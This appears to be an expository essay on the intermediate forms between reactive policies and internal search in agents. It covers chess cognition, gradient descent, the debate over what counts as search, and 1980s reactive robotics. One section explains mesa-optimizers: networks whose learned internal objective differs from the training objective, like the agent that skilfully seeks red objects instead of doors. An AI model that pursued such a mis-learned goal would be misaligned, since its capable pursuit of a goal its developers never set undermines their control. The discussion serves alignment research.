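# Intermediate forms between reactive heuristics and general-purpose internal search

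## Stored responses, search and training by small steps

An agent (an animal, a robot or a computer program) can choose its next action by using a response that earlier learning or a programmer has already fixed for the situation. It can also work out where several possible actions would lead and take the one with the best result. The first method is faster and needs no knowledge of consequences, while the second can cope with situations that nobody prepared for. Many forms fall between these two. An agent may look only one step ahead, keep stored predictions of where it will end up, take a goal as part of its input, or plan well in only one kind of problem. These forms bear on the open question of whether, and how, training could turn a neural network's set of reactions into a general ability to search.

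A strong chess player uses both ways of choosing a move. Often the player recognises the type of position at a glance, and a good move comes to mind with it. A few moves later, the player may have to work it out: if the rook takes, the queen takes back, and then the knight gives check and wins the queen.

Psychologists have argued for decades over how much each ability contributes. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, reports that Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that world-class players did not examine many more moves than weaker experts, but identified the promising ones much sooner. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position in five seconds than a strong amateur did in 15 minutes. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed 63 players, from candidate masters to the world elite,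 positions for five seconds each and asked which side stood better and by how much. Playing strength accounted for 44% of the variance in the players' errors. Five seconds leaves little time for calculation, so a good deal of chess skill must lie in recognition.

Extra thinking time still helps. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' classical games, at about three minutes a move, with their rapid games, at under thirty seconds. Blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves in the rapid games, which they took as evidence that search is important. Gobet thought the same figures pointed the other way, because cutting thinking time more than sixfold had increased blunders by only 36.5%, a small rise if grandmasters relied mainly on search. Neither side had a prediction of how large the rise should be, so the figures can't settle the disagreement.

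A far larger set of games suggests that players mix the two. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million games. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much better a move it would find with a deep search than with a shallow one. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search gained more, especially if they were stronger players. Stockfish also mixes the two, since a neural network quickly estimates who is ahead and a search over future moves refines that estimate.

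### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for these mixtures comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A *state* is everything about the agent's situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, that is roughly the arrangement of the pieces and whose turn it is. A *policy* is a rule that maps the agent's state to an action, such as "in this position, castle". A *stored-response policy* returns its action without comparing alternatives. It may be a literal table with one entry per state, or a trained network, which can also give sensible answers for positions that were not in its training data.

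A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting, for instance 1 for giving checkmate and 0 for any other move. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, the same reward a step later counts as 0.9, and a step after that as 0.81. The total is the *return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

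A *value function* estimates the expected return from a state. With the rewards above and no discounting, a position has a value of 0.7 if the player goes on to give checkmate from it in seven games out of ten. A *transition model* represents which state follows each action in each state, or how likely each possible next state is. A player who knows that an opponent will almost certainly recapture on a given square has part of a transition model.

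*Decision time* is the moment of acting, as opposed to the earlier period of training. A *model-free* agent chooses from stored values or responses, while a *model-based* agent computes values from a transition model. The two are easy to confuse, because values obey a rule that links each state to the next:

$$v(s) = \text{the average of } \big[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ the state that follows. During training, a program with a transition model can apply this rule repeatedly, choosing the best action in each state, until the values settle. It can then store the best action for every state in a table and discard the model. An agent that only reads this table does no planning at decision time, even though producing the table took a great deal of planning. Clever behaviour is therefore poor evidence of search, since the agent may only be looking up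 stored results.

### Training by small steps

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *training loss*, a measure of how badly the network is doing; where reward trains the agent, lower loss means higher expected reward. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeats one small change many times:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

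The gradient $\nabla L$ has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step subtracts the gradient, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$, from the weights, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient at each step from a random sample of the data. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so it gives no information about a much better network whose weights are far from them.

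Local improvement is a fair description of training over many steps but a poor one of any single step, which may raise the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on the full data at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss along one direction is a simple valley with curvature $a$. Each step then multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $(1 - \eta a)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so once $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$ the steps overshoot by more each time. In the experiments, the sharpness climbed to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there. From then on, the loss fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones. In *Rod Flow* (2026), a mathematical model of the same process, the loss also falls on average despite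 local rises. These rises come from steps swinging across a steep valley and are not directed towards a distant improvement.

Intermediate forms matter because training proceeds by small steps. Suppose a search routine needs four parts: a supply of candidate actions, a transition model to predict their results, a score for those results, and a comparison that passes the best candidate to the output. If three parts are missing, the fourth does not improve the agent's behaviour, so the gradient gives almost no push towards building it.

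A toy calculation shows how weak the training signal can be when a benefit depends on four parts together. Let each part have a strength $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the loss be $(1 - u_1 u_2 u_3 u_4)^2$. When every strength is 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to any one of them is about −0.002. A single part that is useful by itself, with loss $(1 - u)^2$, has a slope of −1.8 at the same strength, which is about 900 times steeper. If all four parts start at exactly zero, their slopes are also zero and training never changes them.

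Real networks may avoid this difficulty, since part of a search routine may be useful for another purpose. A function that scores chess positions improves a player that looks only one move ahead. A transition model may help a network that also has to predict what it will observe next. Parts like these could develop long before anything resembling full search, and each one that lowers the loss on its own gives training an intermediate step toward it.

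*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition reachability. A method that improves by local steps can arrive at an algorithm only if performance rises more or less steadily along some path to it. The paper raises the concern that search algorithms are complex, so a large portion of one might have to be present before it improves performance at all. This argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment to test it. The same reasoning implies that training can stop at a partial form of search, because a partial form that already earns nearly all the available reward leaves little to gain from anything more elaborate.

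### Optimizers inside trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when a trained network would itself carry out a search. They define an *optimizer* as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on some objective function, which must be "explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, plans, policies or strategies. A planning program that generates routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer, and so is gradient descent, which searches over weights.

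A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition. It keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Image classifiers are generally similar, because training has tuned them for low error and they do no optimizing themselves. Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, so behaviour alone can't settle it. A complete table of perfect chess moves and a program that searches every game to its end could play identically, but only the program would be an optimizer. Others draw the line elsewhere. *Selection vs Control*, an essay written in reply, points out that the definition excludes thermostats and perhaps guided missiles, which steer towards a target without trying out alternatives.

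If training produces a network that searches, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and the searching network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they translate as "below". Programmers specify the base optimizer's objective, which is the loss or the reward, but not the objective that the network's internal search uses. Training merely favours one that gives good results in the training situations.

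The paper illustrates the gap with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. A stored-response policy can also fail in an unfamiliar maze, but internal search poses a particular danger because the agent can compute new routes to the wrong target. Its skill may therefore carry over to new situations even though the intended goal does not.

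"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises a second concern, that powerful search might appear in systems whose programmers never meant to build it and lead to extreme actions far outside the intended range. The paper does not treat the systems of 2019 as containing dangerous mesa-optimizers. A footnote also concedes that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an unsafe goal. This is a large concession, because the paper's case for looking inside the network relies on a link between search and that kind of pursuit.

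Another problem with the definition is that it sorts systems into optimizers and everything else, while the concern about them is a matter of degree. An agent that predicts the results of two actions, scores both and takes the better one is already searching, though only over two options. How concerning such an agent is depends on how far ahead it looks, how many kinds of problem it can handle and whether its goal can change.

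### The parcel example

A small building makes these differences easier to compare. An agent stands at an entrance with a left and a right door. Each door opens onto a junction, which also has a left and a right door, each leading to a room. There are four positions, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and each holds one of four rooms, A, B, C and D. One room holds a parcel. The agent cannot turn back, so it makes exactly two choices and enters only one room. It receives a reward of 1 if the parcel is there and 0 if not, and no reward for passing through a junction.

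The state is the agent's location and any information in its input. The transition model specifies which junction or room lies behind each door. The first door brings no reward under any policy, but it determines whether the second door can bring one. If the agent chooses each door by tossing a coin and the discount factor is 0.9, the value at the junction next to the parcel is 0.5 and the value at the other junction is 0. From the entrance, the agent has an even chance of reaching the useful junction one step later, so the value at the entrance is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225.

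The example has three settings. In setting 1, the rooms keep their positions and the parcel is always in the same room, say room C, so the agent faces the same situation at the entrance on every run.

In setting 2, the rooms still keep their positions, from A at 1 to D at 4, but the parcel moves between runs. The input specifies which room holds the parcel, so there are four possible inputs at the entrance, one for each room.

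In setting 3 the parcel moves as before, and someone also shuffles the four rooms among the four positions before each run, so room C may be behind any of the four pairs of doors. The input now contains the name of the parcel's room and a floor plan showing where each room is. The rooms can be arranged in 24 ways, and the parcel can be in any of the four, so the agent can meet 96 different inputs at the entrance. A third row of doors, with eight rooms behind it, would raise the number to 322,560.

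## What counts as search

Few people would object to calling it search if an agent in the parcel building simulated all four routes and took the one that ends at the parcel. People disagree about other cases, such as a missile that steers by a model of its target without evaluating a second course, or a formula that returns the best possible answer without trying any wrong ones. AI safety researchers have argued over such cases since 2019, mostly in essays and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The definition matters because researchers must decide what counts as search before they can check whether a trained network does it.

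### The rival definitions

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process can produce any option in some space, get feedback on how good it is and try again, and only its final output matters. A *control* process gets a single run through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try several courses and then choose the best, so each correction affects the result and changes which corrections remain possible.

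In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) builds on Demski's idea of selection and defines search as "a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one". The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Vendrov uses this definition to argue that training rarely favours search inside networks.

Two days later, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) offered a different definition in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The range needn't include every possible problem, since handling them all would be computationally hopeless. The process can find its plan by any method and need not list actions and evaluate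 each one, though an outsider can check that the search worked by evaluating the plan's consequences.

Alex Turner suggested in the comments that "general-purpose planning" would be a better name, since "search" brings to mind programs that generate options and throw most of them away. Turner then noticed that "planning" has the same problem, because it also names a subfield of AI. Wentworth preferred to keep "search" and the comparison with standard search algorithms, arguing that they don't simply generate and discard whole plans either.

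Oliver Sourbut thought the definition slightly too general. Sourbut breaks a decision into three operations: *propose* candidates, *promote* some over others, and *act* on the result. If there is only one proposal, there is nothing to promote it over, so Sourbut calls the process a *reaction* and reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals.

### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases. Some entries are the authors' own judgments, and the rest follow from their wording. Turner's proposal would change only the name of the last column.

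| Case | Selection | Weighs several proposals | Evaluates many candidates | Goal in, plan out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Climbing plant | No | Yes, weakly | Slightly | No |
| Guided missile with a model but no search | No | No | No | No |
| Least squares by matrix inversion | No | No | No | Disputed |
| A* path-finding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes, inside a controller | Yes | Yes | Only within chess |

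A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting, which is not search under any of the definitions. Demski, who is unsure how real missiles work, imagines one that tracks its target with a simple world model and calculates its course from explicit formulas. It has a model and an objective within that model but computes only one course, so having a transition model is not enough for search.

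Whether plants search depends on the definition. Demski groups them with very complicated thermostats, but Sourbut reaches a different conclusion about climbing plants. Their shoots, which are in effect proposals, spread in several directions and test supports and light, and the plant then grows along the routes that turn out well.

Part of this disagreement is about whether the options being searched are in the world or in a model of it. Wentworth's earlier essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) describes someone looking for the heaviest rock in a pile that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance scale, keeping the best so far, or they can weigh every rock, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. The first method searches the world and the second searches a model. A climbing plant searches the world,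 since it has to grow a shoot to test it, while an agent that simulates routes before opening a door searches a model. By the essay's older usage, thermostats, missiles and even water flowing downhill also search, all of them in the world.

Least squares causes the most trouble. Suppose someone has two measurements, $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, and wants the slope $w$ of a line $y = wx$ that fits them best. The squared error is

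$$L(w) = (2 - w)^2 + (3 - 2w)^2$$

One method tries every slope from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the best of the 31, which is 1.6. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 starts at 0, moves to 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.4, and closes in on 1.6. A formula gives the answer directly:

$$w = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 3}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{8}{5} = 1.6$$

With many slopes to fit at once, the division becomes a matrix inversion, $w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ the measured results.

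Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would count the least-squares formula as search, which Vendrov thought "quite strange" because the formula computes the best answer without evaluating any possibilities. Another commenter thought the definition would also include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out a small table, but it doesn't settle whether least squares counts. The formula handles infinitely many sets of measurements but only one kind of goal, so the answer depends on whether one counts problems or kinds of problem. Sourbut treats matrix inversion as a very good heuristic. Search could still happen earlier, when someone considers whether inversion suits the problem or whether there are too many dimensions for it to be practical.

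Writers split differently over gradient descent. Vendrov and Wentworth call it search, but Sourbut classes each step as a reaction because the gradient yields exactly one proposed change. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) lists gradient descent as a selective process, but a reader objected that it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. They all agree on how gradient descent works, so an experiment on it would not settle the disagreement.

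The same difficulty could arise inside a trained network. MIT CSAIL's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes a proof that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can hold a linear model in its hidden states and update it with simple learning algorithms. Even if people understood completely how a network fits a linear model this way, they would still disagree about whether it searches.

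A* path-finding, a standard method for finding short routes, satisfies everyone. It keeps a list of unfinished routes and gives each a score:

$$f = g + h$$

Here $g$ is the distance covered so far and $h$ is an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight line to the destination. Suppose one route has covered 400 km with an estimated 900 to go, and another has covered 300 km with an estimated 1,100 to go. A* extends the first route before the second because its total is lower, 1,300 km rather than 1,400. It makes many such comparisons, mostly between partial routes, and it accepts any start and destination on the map. As Wentworth points out, though, it doesn't generate complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle and discard the bad ones.

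A chess program is both a controller and a selector in Demski's terms. It plays each game once and every move matters, but it picks each move by trying out many candidates internally. It fits Wentworth's definition less well because its goal is always to win at chess, even though it can start from any legal position.

### Two properties under one word

These verdicts differ because people use "search" for two different properties. Vendrov's definition concerns how much comparison happens at decision time, and Wentworth's concerns how wide a range of goals the process accepts. A* has a lot of both, so nobody disputes that it is search. A chess program does a lot of comparison but accepts only one kind of goal.

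The parcel building shows that an agent can have either property without the other. In setting 3, where someone shuffles the rooms, an agent that only ever looks for room C could trace all four routes on the floor plan and take the one that ends there. It would be comparing four candidates for a single goal. In setting 2, where only the parcel moves, a four-row table from the parcel's room to the correct doors accepts four goals without comparing any candidates.

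Vendrov and Wentworth agree that people evaluate few complete plans, but they classify human planning differently. Vendrov guesses that people evaluate a few dozen plans for a typical problem and calls such reasoning "not very search-like". Wentworth treats human problem-solving as the leading example of general-purpose search. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries, for example, finds a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. With 10 possible hours and 12 shops, there are 120 combinations, but checking the hours and then the shops takes at most 22 steps.

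Leon Lang, a commenter, objected that finding a suitable shop still means going through options, even if a computer does so in a database. Wentworth accepted that generating and discarding options is fine for small subproblems, but said that most of the work is in reducing a big problem to small ones. This kind of planning therefore still involves comparison, but much less than comparing every complete plan would.

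NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, measure this narrowing in bits. Finding one solution among $2^N$ candidates takes $N$ bits of optimization, and a process can gain some of those bits without looking at any candidate individually. Choosing among the four rooms takes two bits, and an agent that learns the parcel is behind the right-hand door has gained one of them before examining any room. Looking inside a network for a list of complete plans could therefore miss a search that rules out whole groups of plans at once.

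#### Degree or sharp line

Researchers who want a sharp line between search and reactive heuristics have a practical reason. A process that scores options against an explicit goal should keep finding options that score well in unfamiliar situations, as long as its model is still accurate there, while a set of reactions may stop working. If that difference is real, it would be useful to know which kind of system one has.

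Demski tried several criteria for search and found a counterexample to each. Perfect feedback on every option fails because gradient descent often works from noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still isn't searching. It also isn't enough that one choice leaves later choices unchanged. That is true of slot machines with fixed odds, but every pull still counts toward the gambler's winnings or losses. Demski's best candidate was whether only the final result matters or every result along the way does too. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it selects among organisms while they are living their only lives.

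The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition on the LessWrong page *Optimization*, last edited in May 2026, also starts from the observer's point of view. It calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process", one that makes the outcome easy to predict. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an ordinary player without knowing which moves it will make. The definition then describes a search for plans predicted to hit unlikely targets, which is a claim about how the process works.

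If search is only a matter of degree, even a thermostat is a borderline case. *searching for searching for search* (2024) notes that a thermostat could be described as searching over two options, "up" and "down". The essay then builds a definition broad enough to cover every process that might reasonably count as search, and concludes that this definition is useless for finding search in a network. It recommends looking instead for smaller operations, such as generating, scoring, comparing and eliminating options.

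One usable criterion for search is that a process scores at least two alternatives at decision time. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because it only compares the room's temperature with its setting and doesn't estimate how things would turn out under "down" when it chooses "up". The thermostat argument therefore proves less than it seems to. But very simple agents do meet the criterion, including one that reads two stored numbers and takes the action with the larger. Sourbut counts such agents as deliberating in a very basic way. We therefore learn little about an agent's abilities from knowing that it meets the criterion. We learn more from how many alternatives it compares and how far ahead it predicts their results, both of which are matters of degree.

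### What the agent stores

An agent that compares few options when it decides can still perform well if earlier work has left it with good stored answers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Beren Millidge, 2022) calls computing an answer on the spot *direct* optimization, and learning a mapping from situations to answers *amortised* optimization. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many uses because each later answer takes little. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines the two. Its learned networks suggest good moves and estimate who is ahead, and a tree search starts from those suggestions.

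Stored answers come in several kinds. In setting 1 of the parcel building, with the parcel in room C, a transition model records that the right door leads to the right junction and that the left door there leads to C. A stored prediction might be that an agent choosing doors by coin toss ends up in C on one run in four. A stored value might be the 0.225 calculated earlier for that agent at the entrance. A stored response is only an action, such as "go right".

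Each of these can be computed from the one before with a little extra information. A transition model and a policy yield predictions, adding the rewards yields values, and picking the action with the highest value yields a response. Working backwards is generally impossible. "Go right" is correct whether the parcel is in C or D, and the coin-tosser's value at the entrance is 0.225 wherever the parcel is, so neither identifies the parcel's room. Moving the parcel to room A makes the old response wrong but requires no change to the transition model.

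Storing more about the world therefore makes it easier to serve new goals. The same spreadsheet of rock weights can also be used to find the heaviest rock, or several rocks that add up to a given weight. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares a map to a capital investment for this reason.

Still, what an agent stores doesn't determine how much it compares. The missile has a model and compares nothing. Marvin Minsky described the opposite case in *Deliberation*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*. Suppose a mind holds the rules "if P, do A, then S" and "if S, do B, then Q". It can chain them into a two-step plan from P to Q that it never learned as a whole, and if no two-step chain exists, it can look for a longer one. The "then" part makes this possible. A plain stored response has only "if" and "do", so it has nothing to match to the next rule.

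### Placing the forms

The next table places each form on all three dimensions. The entries describe typical versions.

| Form | Compared at decision time | Goals accepted without retraining | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-response policy | Nothing | One | Responses |
| Stored action values | One stored number per action | One | Values |
| One-step lookahead | The predicted result of each action | Usually one | Transition model and values |
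| Search to a fixed depth | Sequences of actions up to that depth | Usually one | Transition model and values |
| Successor representation | One computed value per action | Any placing of rewards on familiar states | Predictions of future states |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Nothing | Goals similar to those in training | Responses for each pair of situation and goal |
| Domain-specific planner | Many plans or partial plans | One type of goal | Model of one domain |
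| General-purpose search | Anything from a few partial plans to very many | A broad class | Transition model, often with ways of simplifying problems |

It is tempting to read the table as a ladder with general-purpose search on the top rung. To test that, let $c$ be the number of alternatives an agent compares at decision time and $G$ the set of goals it accepts. Agent 2 ranks at least as high as agent 1 only if it does at least as well on both counts:

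$$c_1 \le c_2 \quad \text{and} \quad G_1 \subseteq G_2$$

Four agents for the parcel building can't all be ranked on a single ladder. The simplest has a stored response for reaching room C, with $c = 0$ and one goal. The four-row table also has $c = 0$ but accepts four goals. The agent that traces every route to find room C has $c = 4$ and one goal. A fourth agent traces every route to whichever room its input names, so it has $c = 4$ and four goals. The fourth agent ranks highest and the simplest ranks lowest, but the table and the single-goal tracer can't be ranked against each other, because the table accepts more goals and the tracer has a higher $c$. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order*.

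The same is true of larger systems. A chess program and a route planner accept different goals, and neither program's set of goals contains the other's. General-purpose search also doesn't always compare the most options. The shopper who makes 22 checks accepts a far wider range of goals than a chess program that examines millions of positions, but compares far fewer options.

Training could thus get from the simplest parcel agent to the most capable one in at least two ways. It could add goals to the stored responses and develop comparison later, or develop comparison for a single goal and then extend it to other goals. It could also stop at either of the agents in between.

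## Stored responses in software and robots

The simplest agent in the parcel building only has to store which doors to take. Roboticists in the 1980s built entire machines on this principle and disagreed about how much such machines could ever do. How much a machine of this kind can do depends partly on how it stores its responses.

A literal table needs a separate entry for every state. A set of condition-action rules is usually much shorter because one rule can cover many states. For example, "If something is close in front, stop" works for a chair, a wall or a person, wherever the robot is.

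A table or a simple rule set always gives the same action for the same sensor readings, but a rule set with internal memory can give different actions. For example, a robot that has just hit something may keep backing away for a few seconds, even though its sensors now report a clear path. A policy without memory computes $a = \pi(o)$, where $o$ is the current observation, while a policy with memory computes $a = \pi(o, m)$ and then updates the memory $m$. Using memory this way isn't planning, because the agent still doesn't compare the results of different actions.

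A trained network calculates each response from its weights, rather than from a list of entries or rules, so it can also respond to unfamiliar states. Animal habits are a biological counterpart.

### Sense, plan, act

Early AI researchers started from planning instead. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, used a planner called STRIPS, which described the world as a list of facts. Each action had conditions that had to hold beforehand, facts it would make true and facts it would make false. For example, "go from the hall to the office" required the robot to be in the hall and the door to be open. It made "the robot is in the office" true and "the robot is in the hall" false. Given a goal such as "the box is in the office", the planner looked for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true, with each action's conditions met before it was taken.

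Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls this design sense-plan-act. Sensors feed a model of the world, a planner uses the model to make a plan, and a third part carries out the plan. Information flows only in that direction. Sahota (1994), in *Reactive Deliberation*, lists the strong assumptions the design makes: nobody else acts in the world, nothing changes by itself, actions happen one at a time, and the robot can model everything accurately.

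Outside a laboratory these assumptions fail. The world may change while the robot is planning, or one step may go wrong and leave the robot carrying out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat reports that the result was called "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

### Brooks's layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks divided robot control into layers, a design he called a *subsumption architecture*. He first built a complete control system that only avoided collisions. Once it worked, he left it unchanged and added a layer for wandering, then one for exploring. Each layer consists of small modules that run in parallel and send messages along fixed wires. The modules share no memory, and no central module controls the others.

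The robot was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its bottom layer, level 0, turned the sonar readings into a map of nearby obstacles. One module treated each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, stronger at close range, and added up the forces. If the total was large enough, a module called Runaway made the robot turn and move away. Another module halted the robot if anything was directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways.

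Level 1 makes the robot wander. A module called Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and a module called Avoid bends that heading away from obstacles, using the total force that level 0 has already calculated. Avoid and Runaway now both send commands to the module that turns the robot, so one has to override the other. Avoid does this by *suppression*, in which its message replaces Runaway's at the input of the turning module and blocks further messages from Runaway for a fixed time. If Avoid stops sending messages, the block expires and Runaway's commands reach the turning module again. Brooks also used *inhibition*, which blocks a module's output without replacing it.

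Level 2 gives the robot a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, one module stops the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. A module called Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid, and these suppress the random ones from Wander. Because Avoid still bends each heading around obstacles, the robot could detour around people and continue to its destination. Sometimes a faulty sonar reading put the destination behind a wall. The robot then stopped near the wall, where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled. After it had been idle long enough, it looked for another corridor.

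Pathplan steers towards one destination and tracks how far the robot has travelled. It does not compare routes, despite its name, so these three layers amount to a rule set with memory. Brooks did not rule out planning, however. The paper lists eight levels of competence, and the higher ones include planning routes on a map and planning changes to the world. Only levels 0 and 1 were complete when the paper appeared. The robot had run for several hours without a collision, although the people around it had been careful to move slowly.

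### Pengi and universal plans

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, applied a related idea to the video game Pengo. According to Spector's course notes *Situated Activity*, bees in the game chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin and bees can all kick the blocks to make them slide. The program in Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) plays the penguin without an explicit model of the world, yet its play looks planned. It identifies things by their current role, such as the bee chasing the penguin, so the same rule works for any bee in that role.

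Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's responses by hand, but Marcel Schoppers wanted a computer to produce this kind of response. In his *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), a planner receives a goal but no starting state, and works out before the robot moves how it should react to the situations that might arise. The result is a *universal plan*. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks near a baby who sometimes knocks them down. The robot doesn't need a new plan when this happens, because its stored responses already cover the new arrangement.

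### Ginsberg's counting objection

Matthew Ginsberg, then at Stanford, argued that most universal plans would be far too large to store. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, defines a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. "Think about it" is not an allowed action. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has $n$ sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1.
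2. The sensors are independent, so every combination of readings is a possible situation. There are $2^n$ of them.
3. The current readings are enough to determine the right action, so the agent needs no memory.
4. The agent stores the plan as a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output.

Suppose the agent has $a$ basic actions and can take any combination of them at once. Each situation then allows $2^a$ choices, and the number of possible universal plans is

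$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

A circuit of $g$ gates has $2g + a$ connections to fill, and each can come from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. Each gate is also one of 16 types, so there are at most

$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

different circuits. One circuit can represent only one plan. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more gates.

An agent with 20 sensors and one action can face about a million situations, and it takes about 31,000 gates for there to be as many possible circuits as plans. With 40 sensors, it takes about 15 billion gates. Rounding off the actions doesn't help much, because these figures are already for an agent that only decides whether to act.

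The count includes every possible plan, and most of these assign actions to situations essentially at random. Ginsberg recognised that the useful plans might be much simpler than average but thought their defenders had to show it. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely, so it is hard to see how a few rules could cover neighbouring positions. Neural networks have since learned to play strong, though imperfect, chess without examining any continuations, which weakens this example. Ginsberg also noted that, in the baby example, a person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could even depend on whose baby it is.

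Ginsberg also raised a difficulty with the argument. A computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates, so the same count might seem to show that planning is impossible. Ginsberg answered that people work out what to do in a reasonably predictable world, and that programs could presumably do the same. But a predictable world could also make stored plans smaller, and the replies begin with this point.

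### How far structure helps

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the counting argument applies to any calculation with many inputs. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because a circuit for an arbitrary function of an image grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks are not arbitrary functions, since most combinations of inputs never occur and many of the others call for the same response. Chapman added that Pengi has memory, which the third premise excludes, and that even a little memory can greatly reduce the size of a circuit.

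Ginsberg had offered the test case of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has over 362,880 possible situations. Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack it is shown, and demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Blockhead's decision-making part has only 152 gates.

Blockhead moves a few markers around its view of the scene. One marker sits on the next block to copy, and a second goes to another block with the same letter. A third moves to the top of whatever is piled on that second block. If anything is on top, Blockhead moves the uppermost block to the table and checks again. Once the block it needs is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack and moves the first marker up one block. It never has to distinguish one pile of unwanted blocks from another, so a huge number of arrangements get the same response.

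The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. Chapman also simplified the program by giving that system direct access to the list of blocks. Ginsberg had already criticised an earlier solution for relying on sensors designed for the problem. Chapman defended Blockhead by arguing that almost all of its visual operations are general ones that human vision also seems to have. The task is still forgiving, because unwanted blocks can always go on the table without making the goal harder to reach.

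*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans, which store responses for whole classes of situations, on the grounds that using more memory shortens the average time needed to choose a response. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reports that with $N$ blocks, the number of states grows roughly as $N^N$, but actual universal plans grow only as $N^3$. Going from 9 to 18 blocks therefore multiplies the number of states by about a hundred trillion and the size of the plan by eight. The plans grow more slowly because their rules use variables, so a rule about "any block on top of the one you need" doesn't have to be repeated for every block.

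Agents create some of this structure themselves. Agre and Horswill argue in *Lifeworld Analysis* that agents simplify their activities by maintaining conventions in their surroundings. For instance, someone who always hangs the keys on the same hook doesn't need a procedure for searching the house.

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, showed that structure can't always make a universal plan practical. They proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some families of planning problems have no plan that is small, quick to use and able to reach the goal from every state where it is reachable. "Small" and "quick" mean that memory and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

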